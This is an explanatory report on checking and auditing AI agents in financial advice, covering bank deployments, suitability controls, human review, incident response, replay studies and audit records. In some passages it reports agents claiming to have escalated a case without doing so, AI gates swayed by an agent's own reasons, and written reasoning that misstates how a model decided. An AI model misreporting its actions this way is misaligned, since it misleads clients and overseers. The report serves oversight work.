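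OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* describes how advisers and engineers graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence, then used the grades to improve its instructions. For Debrief, the team assembled examples of different kinds of meeting and tested whether the model recorded the important actions without adding errors. The bank also ran a fixed set of sample questions every day, which can reveal when a change to the model or the library has made a previously correct answer wrong.

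Advisers review and edit Debrief's drafts before finalising them. Because they attended the meeting, they can compare the notes with what they remember. An adviser who asks the assistant about an unfamiliar tax rule can't check the answer from memory and needs to open the source.

OpenAI, which supplies the model, reports that more than 98% of adviser teams use the assistant. It doesn't report an error rate, a pass mark for the tests or how often advisers correct a draft. Such wide use suggests that advisers find the tool helpful, but they could be missing its mistakes.

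The bank has since begun using agents to help support staff open accounts, handle service requests and move money, according to Celent's *Morgan Stanley Wealth Management* (2026). In July, Almazora's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley planned to start testing 24-hour client-facing assistants later that summer. The bank said that people would oversee the agents at all times and that the agents would not make portfolio decisions on their own.

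Almazora adds that agents at the Swiss bank UBS can carry out trades and transfers once an adviser has approved them. If the adviser misses an error at that point, the agent could wrongly move a client's money as well as misinform the client.

### Lloyds' assistant for customers

Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, designed an assistant that talks to customers in its app about spending, saving and investments. When a customer asks about a payment, the assistant can break the request into steps and make the transaction, according to Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025). It answers questions about past transactions by translating the customer's words into code that searches the data (FStech, *Lloyds pilots agentic AI assistant for mobile customers*). If the code selects the wrong month, the customer will get a real figure, but for a month they didn't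 ask about.

Lloyds first gave the assistant to about 7,000 employees and planned to release it to customers in early 2026. When Retail Banker International reported on the test, employees had tried the assistant 12,000 times, an average of fewer than two times each. If one answer in 1,000 contained a serious error, 12,000 trials would produce about 12 such errors, and the employees would have to notice them. Bank employees also tend to know more about financial products than customers do, so they may ask clearer questions.

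Lloyds' assistant replies instantly, so the customer is normally the first person to read an answer. It can refer customers to expert staff, according to FF News. Financial Reporter's *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant* quotes the bank's chief data officer, who says a "robust AI assurance framework and guardrails" underpin the assistant. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a list of forbidden topics to a second model that checks every answer. The number of trials doesn't show how many answers were wrong or how many should have gone to a person.

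Reviewing every reply in advance is impractical for a popular service. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, had handled more than three billion client interactions by 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). The review predicts that assistants will take over routine questions while people handle complaints, complex products and emotionally sensitive decisions. This division works only if the assistant recognises when a routine question has become a difficult one, as when the pension client moves from asking about her allowance to asking whether to use it.

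In May 2026, Lloyds announced Envoy, an internal platform where its teams build and share agents from ready-made templates (Financial IT, *Lloyds Banking Group Unveils Envoy*, 2026). Shared templates could help a bank apply the same controls to every agent, but a fault in a template could also spread to every agent built from it.

### Controls on unsuitable advice

Unsuitable advice needs separate controls. These are the main options, applied to the pension example.

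| Control | Use in the pension case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required client facts | The agent must know her age, income, savings and spending plans | It may obtain a fact and ignore it |
| Fixed suitability rule | Software blocks advice to lock away money she needs before 57 | It covers only situations the firm foresaw |
| Approved wording | Software adds a standard warning about access to the money | A warning does not make the advice suitable |
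| Topic limits | The agent explains the allowance but makes no recommendation | She gets less help |
| Referral | An adviser takes over the conversation | It takes staff time and delays the answer |

Required facts matter because a model that has little information about a client may rely on its own assumptions. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama tended to default to a low tolerance for risk, whereas GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. A client with little information on file could therefore get different advice depending on which model the firm uses. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, includes sample rules for a financial adviser. These forbid personalised advice based on incomplete information, even if the client insists or is short of time.

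Requiring an agent to look up a fact doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with questions about selling Indian mutual funds. In one case, the investor lived abroad, so the fund had to withhold tax and would pay about 536,000 rupees. An agent that assumed the investor lived in India would quote about 553,000. Weaker agents made assumptions of this kind or applied an outdated tax rule. When the researchers made residency or a similar fact a required input, the agents looked it up but sometimes left it out of the calculation. The newest models gathered the facts without being told to. The researchers chose the two main models because they had failed in earlier runs, so the test shows how such errors arise but not how common they are.

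A fixed rule in ordinary software avoids this problem by taking the decision away from the model. The rule could compare when the client needs her money with when she can withdraw it from her pension, and block the recommendation if she needs it sooner. But the rule only works if someone has recorded her plan to buy a flat as a date and an amount, since a mention in old meeting notes would not trigger it.

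Firms still need such rules when models have more information about products and markets. When Ross and Lo repeated their test of investment advice with web search switched on, the four models spread clients' money across more kinds of investment, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. Ross and Lo point out that checking individual answers can easily miss this fault, since each portfolio may look sensible on its own. To find it, a firm has to compare the advice given to many clients.

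A firm can have software insert approved disclosures word for word and use a model to check the rest of the answer. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes four yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer states its limits and whether it refers the user to a professional when necessary. In one example, a summary of a bank's annual report passed only two of the four. It disclosed no limitations and presented a growth forecast of 4% to 6% with the same certainty as past results.

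Topic limits are harder to apply well because an unsafe question can receive a safe answer. *FinGuard* (2026) includes a test set of 1,020 questions and answers that three financial experts labelled for breaches of financial rules. They judged 72.9% of the questions unsafe but only 30.9% of the answers. At least 42% of the pairs therefore had an unsafe question and a safe answer, and a filter that checked only questions would have blocked them needlessly. The same filter would let through the set's safe questions with unsafe answers. The set was built around possible violations, so these shares are not typical of clients' questions, but they are a good reason to check both the question and the answer.

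### When an agent should ask, decline or refer

An agent that lacks a necessary fact can ask the client for it, but older models rarely do. In another part of their study, Yadav and colleagues gave three models a single figure with an ambiguous label, such as "growth", and asked for something else. The models answered wrongly in 96 of 126 cases, compared with 7 of 126 when they had all the relevant figures with clear labels. They asked the user a question in only one of the 162 answers based on ambiguous data.

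Researchers asked GPT-4.1 how much new money had flowed into Indian equity funds. It answered 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), which was the change in the funds' total assets. The actual inflow was 29,329 crore. An LLM judge caught such errors only when the researchers told it what each field meant.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, was wrong in 38 of 126 cases and usually pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. The researchers also reduced wrong answers from one smaller model by telling it to state what the question asked for and what each figure measured before it answered. The improvement came mostly from the model asking the user more questions.

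An agent can also ask for too much information. A client who only wants to know when the tax year ends shouldn't have to list her savings first. *FinInteract* (2026), a set of 173 ambiguous financial questions, can't measure this problem because every question in it needs clarification, so a model isn't penalized for always asking. A firm should therefore add questions that need no clarification to its tests and count how often the agent asks for information it doesn't need.

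When asking the client would not help, the agent should decline or refer the case to a person. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed design for teams of people and agents, has the agent declare that it is abstaining and choose a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a lack of authority. The system records the decision and passes the case to the right person. If the agent abstains too often, the firm can use the recorded reasons to find missing documents or unclear rules.

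The design also lets an agent ask a staff member a question during a task and use a default answer if nobody replies in time. A default answer may be harmless for a routine order, but in financial advice the default should be to make no recommendation.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Human sign-off has a major advantage over automatic checks because an adviser may know things that aren't in the system. The adviser can also phone the client to ask why they want to put a large sum into a pension. Sign-off makes a named person responsible for the advice, and firms have legal duties to supervise what they send to clients.

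The main objection to human review is that reviewers may accept a draft because it reads well. EY in the Netherlands argues that the most dangerous hallucinations are usually subtle. A reader might spot an invented company but overlook a slightly altered percentage or a date that is off by a year. This is a specialist's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits FinGround's difficulty with figures that were nearly right.

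*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how readily people change their minds after reading an AI's advice. In it, 455 online participants each made eight decisions about matters such as debt, investments and retirement. They chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then choose again. Every problem had two good options, and in the last two decisions the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

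When the AI had given advice on every decision, participants who did not consider themselves experts switched to its option 73.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who rated their own financial skills highest. The AI also argued against choices that were already good, so some people may have switched only because its explanation was well written.

The gap between the groups suggests that a firm should be careful about assigning reviews to junior staff who are unsure of the rules. The figures do not show how many errors a professional reviewer would miss, because the participants were not advisers and the AI never recommended a bad option.

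The researchers also tested what happens when an AI sometimes declines to advise. For about half of the participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the earlier decisions, chosen at random. The self-described experts in this group later accepted its advice 53.3% of the time, up from 38.2%, even though the advice was no better. Among the other participants, acceptance was slightly lower, at 68.1%, but that difference could be due to chance. The experts' response would help a firm whose agent abstains at the right moments, but people could also trust an agent too much if it abstains at the wrong ones.

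Experienced reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice and justified warnings. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of hospital radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using AI results because weighing them took too much effort. Advisers could likewise stop using a checker that raises many false alarms.

Time pressure may make both problems worse. Shaw (2026) reports in *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia* that the bank executive thinks AI may let advisers triple their client loads. An adviser who went from 100 clients to 300 and worked the same hours would have a third as much time for each. AI would save some time on notes and searches, but the adviser would also have to check drafts for three times as many clients.

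A reviewer and an automatic check may miss the same errors, so their misses can't be assumed to be independent. Suppose an agent gives 50 hallucinated answers and an automatic check catches 40 of them. If the misses were independent, a reviewer who catches half of all errors would be expected to find five of the remaining ten. But if the check has already removed the obvious errors, the last ten may be ones that a reviewer also tends to miss, and nearly all of them could reach clients.

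A firm can measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to some of the drafts they see, counting how many they correct, and removing the rest before anything goes out. The added errors should include unsuitable recommendations as well as wrong figures. The results would be a much better measure of the value of sign-off than the number of drafts reviewers approve.

### What a firm does after it finds an error

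Shoeibi and colleagues provide a template for reporting incidents that covers what happened and when, which systems and people the error affected, its root cause, the immediate action taken and the lessons learned. They also assign responsibility in advance. For automatic checks, the owner of the technology does the daily work, while the owner of the business is accountable if the checks fail.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an adviser notices that the agent has told a client she can pay in only £2,000. The firm could respond as follows:

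1. It stops the agent from answering questions about the allowance and refers them to advisers.
2. It traces the answer to the old page with the £40,000 limit and corrects the page's dates, so that the search no longer returns it for the current year.
3. It searches its records for every other answer that relied on that page and works out what each client should have received.
4. It contacts those clients with the correct figure and an explanation.
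5. It adds the question to its regular tests and switches the topic back on once the agent passes.

The firm should add several versions of the new test question, because the agent could pass one and still fail when a client words the question differently. One version should ask about the allowance in 2021-22, for which £40,000 is the correct answer. Without that version, an engineer might delete the old page and cause a new error.

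The EY template covers whom an incident affected, but it has no separate entry for contacting clients or putting them in the position they should have been in. An advice firm would need to add both, because correcting the document protects only clients who ask later.

A firm should decide which clients to contact first based on the harm they face and how soon it becomes difficult to reverse. Clients who received the £2,000 figure have until 5 April to pay in more, so the firm should contact them within days. If they miss the deadline, they may still be able to carry the unused allowance forward. A client who relied on an answer of £34,000 and paid in too much could face a £4,800 tax bill, and the firm may have to compensate her. The client who paid her flat deposit into a pension may be in the worst position, because she normally can't withdraw it for almost two decades. The firm wouldn't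 find her by searching for answers based on the wrong page, so it would have to search for recommendations that conflict with clients' recorded plans.

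## Running an agent again from its records: an IBM study

In a replay, a firm that has found a suspect answer runs the agent again under stated conditions and compares the result with the record of the first run. This can help an investigator tell a fault that recurs from one that appears only occasionally, and check whether a repair worked. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), by an IBM researcher, sets out a method for such comparisons and applies it to 2,957 agent runs on invented financial tasks.

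### Live reruns and stored responses

Suppose the pension client complains in May 2027 that the agent told her in December that she could pay in another £34,000, when the correct figure was £22,000. In a live rerun, the investigator asks the agent the same question and lets it use the firm's current systems. But a new tax year has begun, so the database now returns contributions since April 2027, and the firm may also have changed its library. If the agent gave a different answer, the investigator would learn little about what went wrong in December.

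Alternatively, the investigator can use stored tool responses. Whenever the agent repeats a tool call from the original run, the system returns the recorded result, so the agent again receives payments of £26,000 and £12,000. Only the model runs again. If it now answers £22,000, the inputs were sufficient for a correct answer, and the model probably mishandled them the first time.

With this method, the system has no stored response to return if the agent makes a call that isn't in the record, such as a separate request for the employer's payments. The system can stop, or it can make the call live and mix data from 2027 with data from 2026. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agents that ends such a replay with an error if anything diverges.

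A system can also store the model's responses. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes one that plays back a whole run without calling the model or the tools again. Playback reproduces the run exactly, but it can't show whether the model would give the same answer again. If someone had altered a stored response, playback would reproduce the alteration.

| Kind of replay | What runs afresh | What it can show | Main weakness |
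|---|---|---|---|
| Live rerun | Model and tools | How the agent behaves now | Data, documents or the model may have changed |
| Stored tool responses | Model only | How the model handles the same inputs | New calls have no stored response |
| Full playback | Neither | Each recorded step | Does not test the model |

The first two kinds of replay require the original model, which may no longer be available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 15 June 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4, one of the main models in the IBM study. An investigator could put the old questions to a newer Claude model, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls rerunning an agent after a provider has changed its models "a new experiment, not a reproduction". A firm that runs an open model itself can keep a copy, but it has to identify the exact file because, as Khatchadourian notes, a local model's name does not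 establish which version ran.

### Five levels of comparison

Two runs can match in some respects and differ in others. Khatchadourian compares them at five levels, shown here with the pension example.

| Level | What has to match | Pension example |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The outcome | Both runs answer £22,000 |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent used | Both use the database, search and calculator |
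| Order of tools | The sequence of calls | Both query the database before searching |
| Arguments | What the agent sent to each tool | Both ask for contributions since 6 April |
| Results | What each tool returned | Both receive £26,000 and £12,000 |

The right level of comparison depends on the question. A client who received the same figure twice may not care which lookup came first, but an engineer who wants to know why the figure was wrong will usually need the arguments and results of the tool calls. The records in the IBM study held only the decisions and the names of the tools in order, so they supported comparisons at the first three levels.

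### Same decision, different path

The study used two sets of 50 invented cases. In the compliance cases, an agent read an alert about a transaction and could check a sanctions list, look up the customer and calculate a risk score. It then had to dismiss, investigate or escalate the alert. In the data-repair cases, the agent received a faulty record, such as one with a missing field, and had to fix, escalate or quarantine it. The study tested seven models, though not all of them completed every case. Each model attempted a case either three or eight times.

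Claude Sonnet 4 made the same data-repair decision in all three trials for 42 of 50 cases (84%), but it called the same tools in the same order in all three for only 13 (26%). So in at least 29 of the 42 cases with a consistent decision, the tools or their order varied.

The follow-up paper, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), instead scores the same runs by the average share of trials that match the most common result for a case. This gives 94.7% for decisions and 67.3% for tool order. The two sets of figures are consistent, and together they imply that two of the three tool sequences matched in 25 cases and all three differed in 12. Anyone who quotes a repeatability score should say which measure it uses, since the same tool sequences score 26% on one measure and 67% on the other.

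In case DQ-001, the agent had to handle a negative trade price. It made the same decision all three times but took different paths, only one of which included a recorded escalation to a person. The records do not show whether the case required escalation. If it did, a log of decisions alone would not have shown the failures in the other two paths.

DFAH-Bench gives the full paths for a similar case, DQ-030, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash decided to escalate all three times:

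1. In the first run, it looked up earlier fixes, then reference data, and then called the tool that refers a case to a person.
2. In the second, it looked up reference data and then earlier fixes.
3. In the third, it looked up earlier fixes and then reference data.

In the second and third runs, the agent answered "escalate" but did not record a call to the escalation tool. An advice agent could similarly tell a client that it has passed her question to an adviser when it has not. The firm would have to look for the tool call to find out, because the agent's reply would be the same either way.

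The reverse happened in some compliance cases, where the agent called the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions. The tool names alone are not enough to tell whether the difference came from what the agent sent to the tools, how the model interpreted the results or how the software read the model's reply.

These opposite patterns can cancel out in an average. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.6% for both decisions and tool order, but the two did not always match. In one data-repair case, all eight runs recorded the decision to fix the fault, but one run tested the fix and never applied it. In another case, all eight runs followed the same path, but one reached a different decision. Reviewers therefore need to see the individual cases as well as the average.

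The study used synthetic cases, and newer models have replaced all seven it tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to how agents behave now. Some later papers cite figures from an earlier version, which covered more than 4,700 runs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, repeats that version's finding that leading models were 50% to 96% repeatable. Khatchadourian has since removed an investment portfolio task with inconsistent totals and labels, along with an analysis of the link between repeatability and accuracy.

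### Why more trials produce less agreement

A case counts as unanimous if every trial gives the same result. Suppose the trials are independent and the agent gives answer *j* with probability *p*ⱼ each time. The chance that all *k* trials agree is:

*U* = Σ *p*ⱼᵏ

If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three trials will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). Eight trials will all agree only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸). The agent is equally consistent in both cases, but the rarer answer has more chances to appear in eight trials.

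In the IBM study, the Claude and Gemini models had three trials per case and the locally run models had eight, so comparing their unanimity rates directly favours Claude and Gemini. Qwen 2.5 7B still made the same decision in all eight trials on 97 of 100 cases, so its high consistency is not due to having few trials.

The formula also shows that a few successful replays are weak evidence that a repair worked. If a fault still occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 73% chance that it will not appear in any of three replays. A firm would need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

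### Faults in the study's own logs

The study's records contained three faults that could easily occur in a firm's audit log.

One mistake concerned temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. The study was meant to use a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible. The logs for the Claude models recorded zero, but the software never sent the setting, so the models ran with the provider's default. This mistake may have caused some of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4's results. A log should hold the request that the software sent, because a separate note of the intended settings can be wrong.

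The software also had to extract a decision from each model's reply. When this failed, it could record a default decision without marking it as one. For data repair, the default was "quarantine", which was also Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision in 49 of the 50 cases. Nobody can now tell how many of these "quarantine" decisions were the model's own, and some of the agreement could come from repeated failures to read the reply.

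Khatchadourian calculated that, in the worst case, 16 hidden defaults among Gemini 2.0 Flash's 300 runs would be enough to erase the average gap between its decision and path scores. An advice firm would face the same problem if its software recorded "no recommendation" whenever it failed to read a reply. In the later tests, an unreadable decision counts as a failure.

Finally, the researchers lost some of the tools' outputs when software rewrote the logs. This affected a disproportionate share of the cases in which the decisions had differed, which an investigator would most want to examine. Some outputs survived only as hashes, short codes computed from the original data. A hash can help confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the lost data from it. Adding corrections as new entries, instead of rewriting old ones, would preserve the original outputs.

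### Missing entries can survive a comparison

Comparing replays with each other would not reveal an entry that is missing from all of them. To demonstrate this, Khatchadourian ran two small models 48 times on simple reconciliation tasks, and every repeat of a case matched exactly. The repeats still matched exactly after the researcher deleted the first tool call from every record and, in a separate test, deleted all the calls.

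One check looked for the tool calls that the task required. It flagged only half of the damaged records, because the calls missing from the other half were optional. Comparing each record with a second one, written as each tool finished, flagged all the damaged records and raised no false alarms. Both records came from the same running program, so a fault that affected both would have gone undetected. In the pension case, the firm's database could keep its own record of queries, which would be a more independent check on the agent's log.

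### Newer models and more detailed records

In July 2026, Khatchadourian tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same kinds of compliance and data-repair cases. This time the records included the arguments and results of each tool call. Each model attempted 100 cases three times, and 570 of the 600 runs were usable. The table shows the average share of a case's runs that matched its most common result.

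| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Order of tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three trials, the lowest possible score is 33%, because one trial always matches itself, so a score of 45% is close to the minimum. Even when a model's three decisions were identical, its full path varied in about two-thirds of cases.

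In case DQ-003, the extra detail showed that Claude Sonnet 5 had less evidence for its decision in one run than in the other two. It used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and decided to escalate each time. But in the first run, it searched the history of earlier fixes with a phrase that returned nothing. In the other two, it used a different phrase and found an entry covering 50 earlier cases, all escalated.

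Exact matching also counts harmless differences. In each run of DQ-003, the agent used different words to explain why it escalated, and this alone would have made the three paths count as different. A low score is a reason for a reviewer to look at what changed, but it does not show that any of the changes mattered.

Agents can be much more repeatable if the task leaves them little choice. In a separate test, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 worked through 50 reconciliation cases that always required the same four lookups. They repeated their decisions, arguments and results exactly across eight trials in all 99 usable groups of runs. A firm could probably get similar consistency on a narrow question, such as how much pension allowance remains, by fixing the steps in advance. This would be harder for a question about what a client should do with her savings.

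### Repeatable answers can be wrong

If an agent makes a confident error, its replays will agree perfectly. For example, one of the small models in the deletion test had to escalate any difference of at least 1,000 cents under the task's rule, but it answered "investigate" in all three trials when the difference was 2,000 cents.

DFAH-Bench also compares two AI gates, which decide whether a banking agent may carry out an action. The study presented 108 invented situations three times each. In each situation, the correct verdict was to allow the action, block it, or, if evidence was missing, send it for review. For example, a gate could not determine whether a referral offer was still open without a record of the current date.

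| Gate | Average agreement across repeats | Correct verdicts | Wrong in all three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its verdict | 93.1% | 82.6% | 9 of 101 situations |
| Chooses from fixed categories | 98.7% | 54.5% | 46 of 105 situations |

The more consistent gate was much less accurate. It allowed the action in 36 of 108 trials in which evidence was missing, while the other gate did so in 6 of 107. A firm that chose between them only by replaying their decisions would have picked the less accurate one, so firms also need to check the verdicts against their rules.

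### When a replay differs from the record

A replay that differs from the record does not show that the record is false. With the 90/10 split, a single replay will differ from the original 18% of the time even if nothing has changed. More replays help to estimate how often the agent gives each answer, but they can't rule out a rare one. If the agent gives the recorded answer 10% of the time, there is about a 12% chance that none of 20 replays will produce it.

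A matching replay also doesn't prove that the record is genuine, because a forger could write down an answer the agent often gives. A firm needs tamper-evident storage to show that nobody has changed the record.

Real research agents can vary a good deal between identical runs. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven times on 18 questions about companies. With the same settings, it met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria in each run. It read an Amazon filing for the wrong financial period in six of the seven runs, and made the same kind of error for three other companies in only some of the runs. An investigator who replayed one of those three cases once could easily fail to reproduce the error.

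The agent could also get the same question wrong for different reasons. In one run of a question it rounded 60.41 to 60, and in another it divided by the wrong revenue figure. An investigator who sees a second wrong answer should therefore check that it has the same cause as the first before concluding that the original fault has been reproduced.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that if a replay differs from the original run, an auditor may not know whether the cause is chance, a new model version or a changed input. The survey recommends recording the model's version and settings so that auditors can separate these causes. It also proposes that auditors regularly replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match and why any differ. Firms could then learn how often an agent's answers normally vary before they have to judge a disputed one.

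Replays can also agree with each other but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restored five copies of each. Tools in the simulation failed at random, and a fixed program replaced the language model. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tool failure rate was 5%, and at 20 points when it was 20%.

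The saved states had omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original. The final outcome was the same in every condition, so comparing outcomes alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Testing a cause by changing one thing

Replay is most useful for explaining an error when the investigator changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about what caused an agent's behaviour needs this kind of evidence, because a reader of the log can see what preceded a failure but not what caused it.

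Suppose the firm thinks the old £40,000 page caused the agent to answer £2,000. It could replay the run several times with the original stored responses and several times with the current page in place of the old one. If the agent keeps answering £2,000 with the old page and answers £22,000 with the current one, the old page is very probably the cause. Nakajima's system reduces the computation these tests need by copying the record up to a chosen step and running only what follows.

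Khatchadourian used a similar test on one of the AI gates. When the gate's input included the agent's written reasons for offering a referral, the gate approved 18 of 20 requests that came after the offer had expired. When Khatchadourian removed the reasons, the gate approved only one of 20. The reasons seem to have made the gate more likely to approve, although removing them also shortened the input, and the test covered a single task.

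Comparing runs can also disprove an explanation that sounds convincing. Galeone and colleagues had a language model diagnose their research agent's failures. For one question, the diagnosis was that correcting a single choice would fix every later calculation. But in another run, the agent made that choice correctly and still failed all eight checks.

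## What a record must hold to explain one piece of advice

A replay can only start from what the firm recorded at the time, so the firm has to choose what to record before it knows which answers will prove wrong. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey from November 2026, Ren, Zhang and colleagues suggest testing that choice by asking whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. The reviewer should be able to establish the agent's inputs, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls, its output and anything a person did about that output, without relying on the agent's own explanation.

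The survey covers trading agents. In its running example, which is invented, an agent reads an altered headline about the chipmaker Nvidia, saves the belief that the company's outlook is positive, and buys shares on two later days. A loss then triggers a review. The pension example has much the same structure, because the agent takes a figure from a bad document and every later step is reasonable.

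### Ten things to record

Ren and colleagues list ten signals, from most to least common in the studies they reviewed. The table replaces their trading examples with pension ones.

| Signal | What it shows | Pension example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Why the agent claims it acted | "I used the current allowance" |
| Time-stamped inputs | What the agent used and when | The allowance page and the time of the search |
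| Model version and configuration | Which model, prompt and settings ran | The versions in use on the day |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed what to which | A search agent sends the limit to a writing agent |
| Evaluation over time | Whether results match the stated confidence | The share of earlier allowance answers that were right |
| State and memory | What the agent saved and later reused | A note that the client has £2,000 left |
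| Order linked to intent | The reason and authority for an action | The client's request and the rule that let the agent answer |
| Human intervention | Who approved, changed or escalated it | An adviser's approval |
| External records | Evidence outside the agent's control | The pension provider's statement |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the decision repeats | A rerun with the same payments and page |

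Most of this applies to advice with little change, but external records are harder to get. A broker confirms every trade. In the survey's example, the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares, while the agent's books show 3,000. Nobody outside the firm normally confirms what a chatbot told a client, so the firm has to create its own evidence, for example by emailing the client a transcript. An advice record also needs the client's circumstances and the exact words shown on the client's screen, neither of which matters much for a trade.

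### Ranking the evidence

Ren and colleagues rank evidence roughly as an auditor would, with the agent's own account at the bottom.

| Level, weakest first | Pension example |
|---|---|
| Agent's own account | Its stated reason for the answer |
| Internal records | The firm's log of the database query |
| Re-performance | A fresh subtraction, or a replay |
| Model inspection | A probe that reads the model's activations |
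| External confirmation | The pension provider's record of contributions |

They recommend that no firm approve any stage of an agent's work on the agent's word alone. This is sensible, but the order of the other levels depends on the question. Redoing a subtraction shows whether the arithmetic is right, whereas a probe only estimates the probability that an answer is wrong. The provider's statement can confirm that the client and her employer paid in £38,000, but it doesn't help with a dispute about what the agent told her.

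One review lists five elements as necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model's version and configuration, and human intervention. None of the studies it covers records all five, and the closest record three. Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded cryptocurrency with real money, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the link between each order and its justification. Authority-Inference Separation, a design in which ordinary software authorises each trade, kept the order links, the approvals and the version of the policy.

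Ren and colleagues call these codes provisional because one person assigned them, often from a summary of a study. The codes describe published research, and a bank's private logs may hold more. The five elements leave out tool calls and the output, which the survey's own test includes, so a firm that recorded only those five might be unable to prove what its agent said.

### A complete record of the £2,000 answer

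Suppose the agent uses the old page on 10 December 2026 and tells the client she can pay in only £2,000. A record that passed the test might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How much more can I pay into my pension this tax year?", 14:02 | The app's log |
| Type of question | Factual, so no approval needed | The model's word only |
| Client facts used | £26,000 from her and £12,000 from her employer since 6 April | The database, which the provider's statement can confirm |
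| Client file | Version 8, which mentions a flat purchase next summer | The database |
| Rule text | "The annual allowance is £40,000", page P12, version 2 | The library's stored copy |
| Rule dates | Saved in May 2022; start and end dates blank | The library |
| Model | Exact version and settings | The request sent and the provider's response |
| Prompt | Version 31, with its full text | The firm's prompt store |
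| Tool calls | Database, search and calculator, each with its request and result | The log of each tool |
| Calculation | £40,000 − £38,000 = £2,000 | The calculator's log, and anyone can redo it |
| Stated reason | "I used the current annual allowance" | The model's word only |
| Detector result | "Supported", after a comparison with P12, version 2 | A second model's word |
| Approval | None | The approval system |
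| Words shown | "You can pay in another £2,000 before 5 April 2027" | The app's log and the client's copy |

Three fields contain model output that nothing else in the record confirms: the stated reason, the detector's result and the type of question. The stated reason is false, because the firm saved the page before the allowance rose to £60,000. The detector's log proves that it returned "supported", but not that the rule was current. The type of question is easier to overlook. If the agent itself classifies a question as factual, nobody will check the answer, so a reviewer should test that classification on a sample of conversations.

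The file version is irrelevant to this answer. But if the agent had recommended that she pay in £22,000, the version number would show that her plan to buy a flat was already on file, and the database query would show whether the agent had looked it up.

### Tracing the old limit back and forward

To find the cause, a reviewer starts from the words on the screen and works backwards. The £2,000 came from the calculator, which received £38,000 and £40,000. The provider's statement confirms the £38,000, so the £40,000 is left to check. That figure came from page P12, which the search had returned. The library held no end date for the page that would have excluded it.

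Ren and colleagues propose linking records for this purpose, with labels such as "derived_from". Each link would also be marked to show whether the system observed it, the agent declared it or somebody inferred it. In this case, the log shows that the model received P12 and sent £40,000 to the calculator. The link between the two is inferred, because the model could have remembered the old limit instead of taking it from P12. Replaying the run with the current page would test the inference.

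The fault could also lie in the agent's instructions. *TRACE* (2026) includes a planted fault in which an instruction file routes invoices under $50,000 through the standard process, although company policy had set the limit at $25,000. The agent so mishandles an invoice for $45,000, and two warnings that the invoice needs a different department's approval are ignored in later steps. A record of only the retrieved documents would omit the cause, so the pension record keeps the full text of the prompt.

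The reviewer then looks for the other affected clients. Suppose a search of the records for P12, version 2, finds 90 answers. In 20 of them, the agent's search had also returned the current page and the agent used £60,000. In another 10, the client had asked about a year in which £40,000 was the right figure. The firm needs to contact only the remaining 60 clients. If it had recorded only the replies, it would have to read every conversation about pensions to find them.

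A search for the page would still miss some clients. An agent with a memory might save the note "£2,000 of allowance left" and reuse it a month later, without reopening P12, when a client asks how to divide her savings. None of the agent designs that Ren and colleagues reviewed records which saved notes each later decision relied on. Ren and colleagues suggest testing a review by planting known faults, then counting the affected decisions it finds and the unaffected ones it wrongly flags. An advice firm could run this test on a copy of its system.

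### Why a model's explanation is a claim to test

In the pension record, a reviewer can disprove the stated reason by looking at a date. It is much harder to check an explanation of how a model weighed several facts about a client. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. Several experiments on financial tasks found such mismatches.

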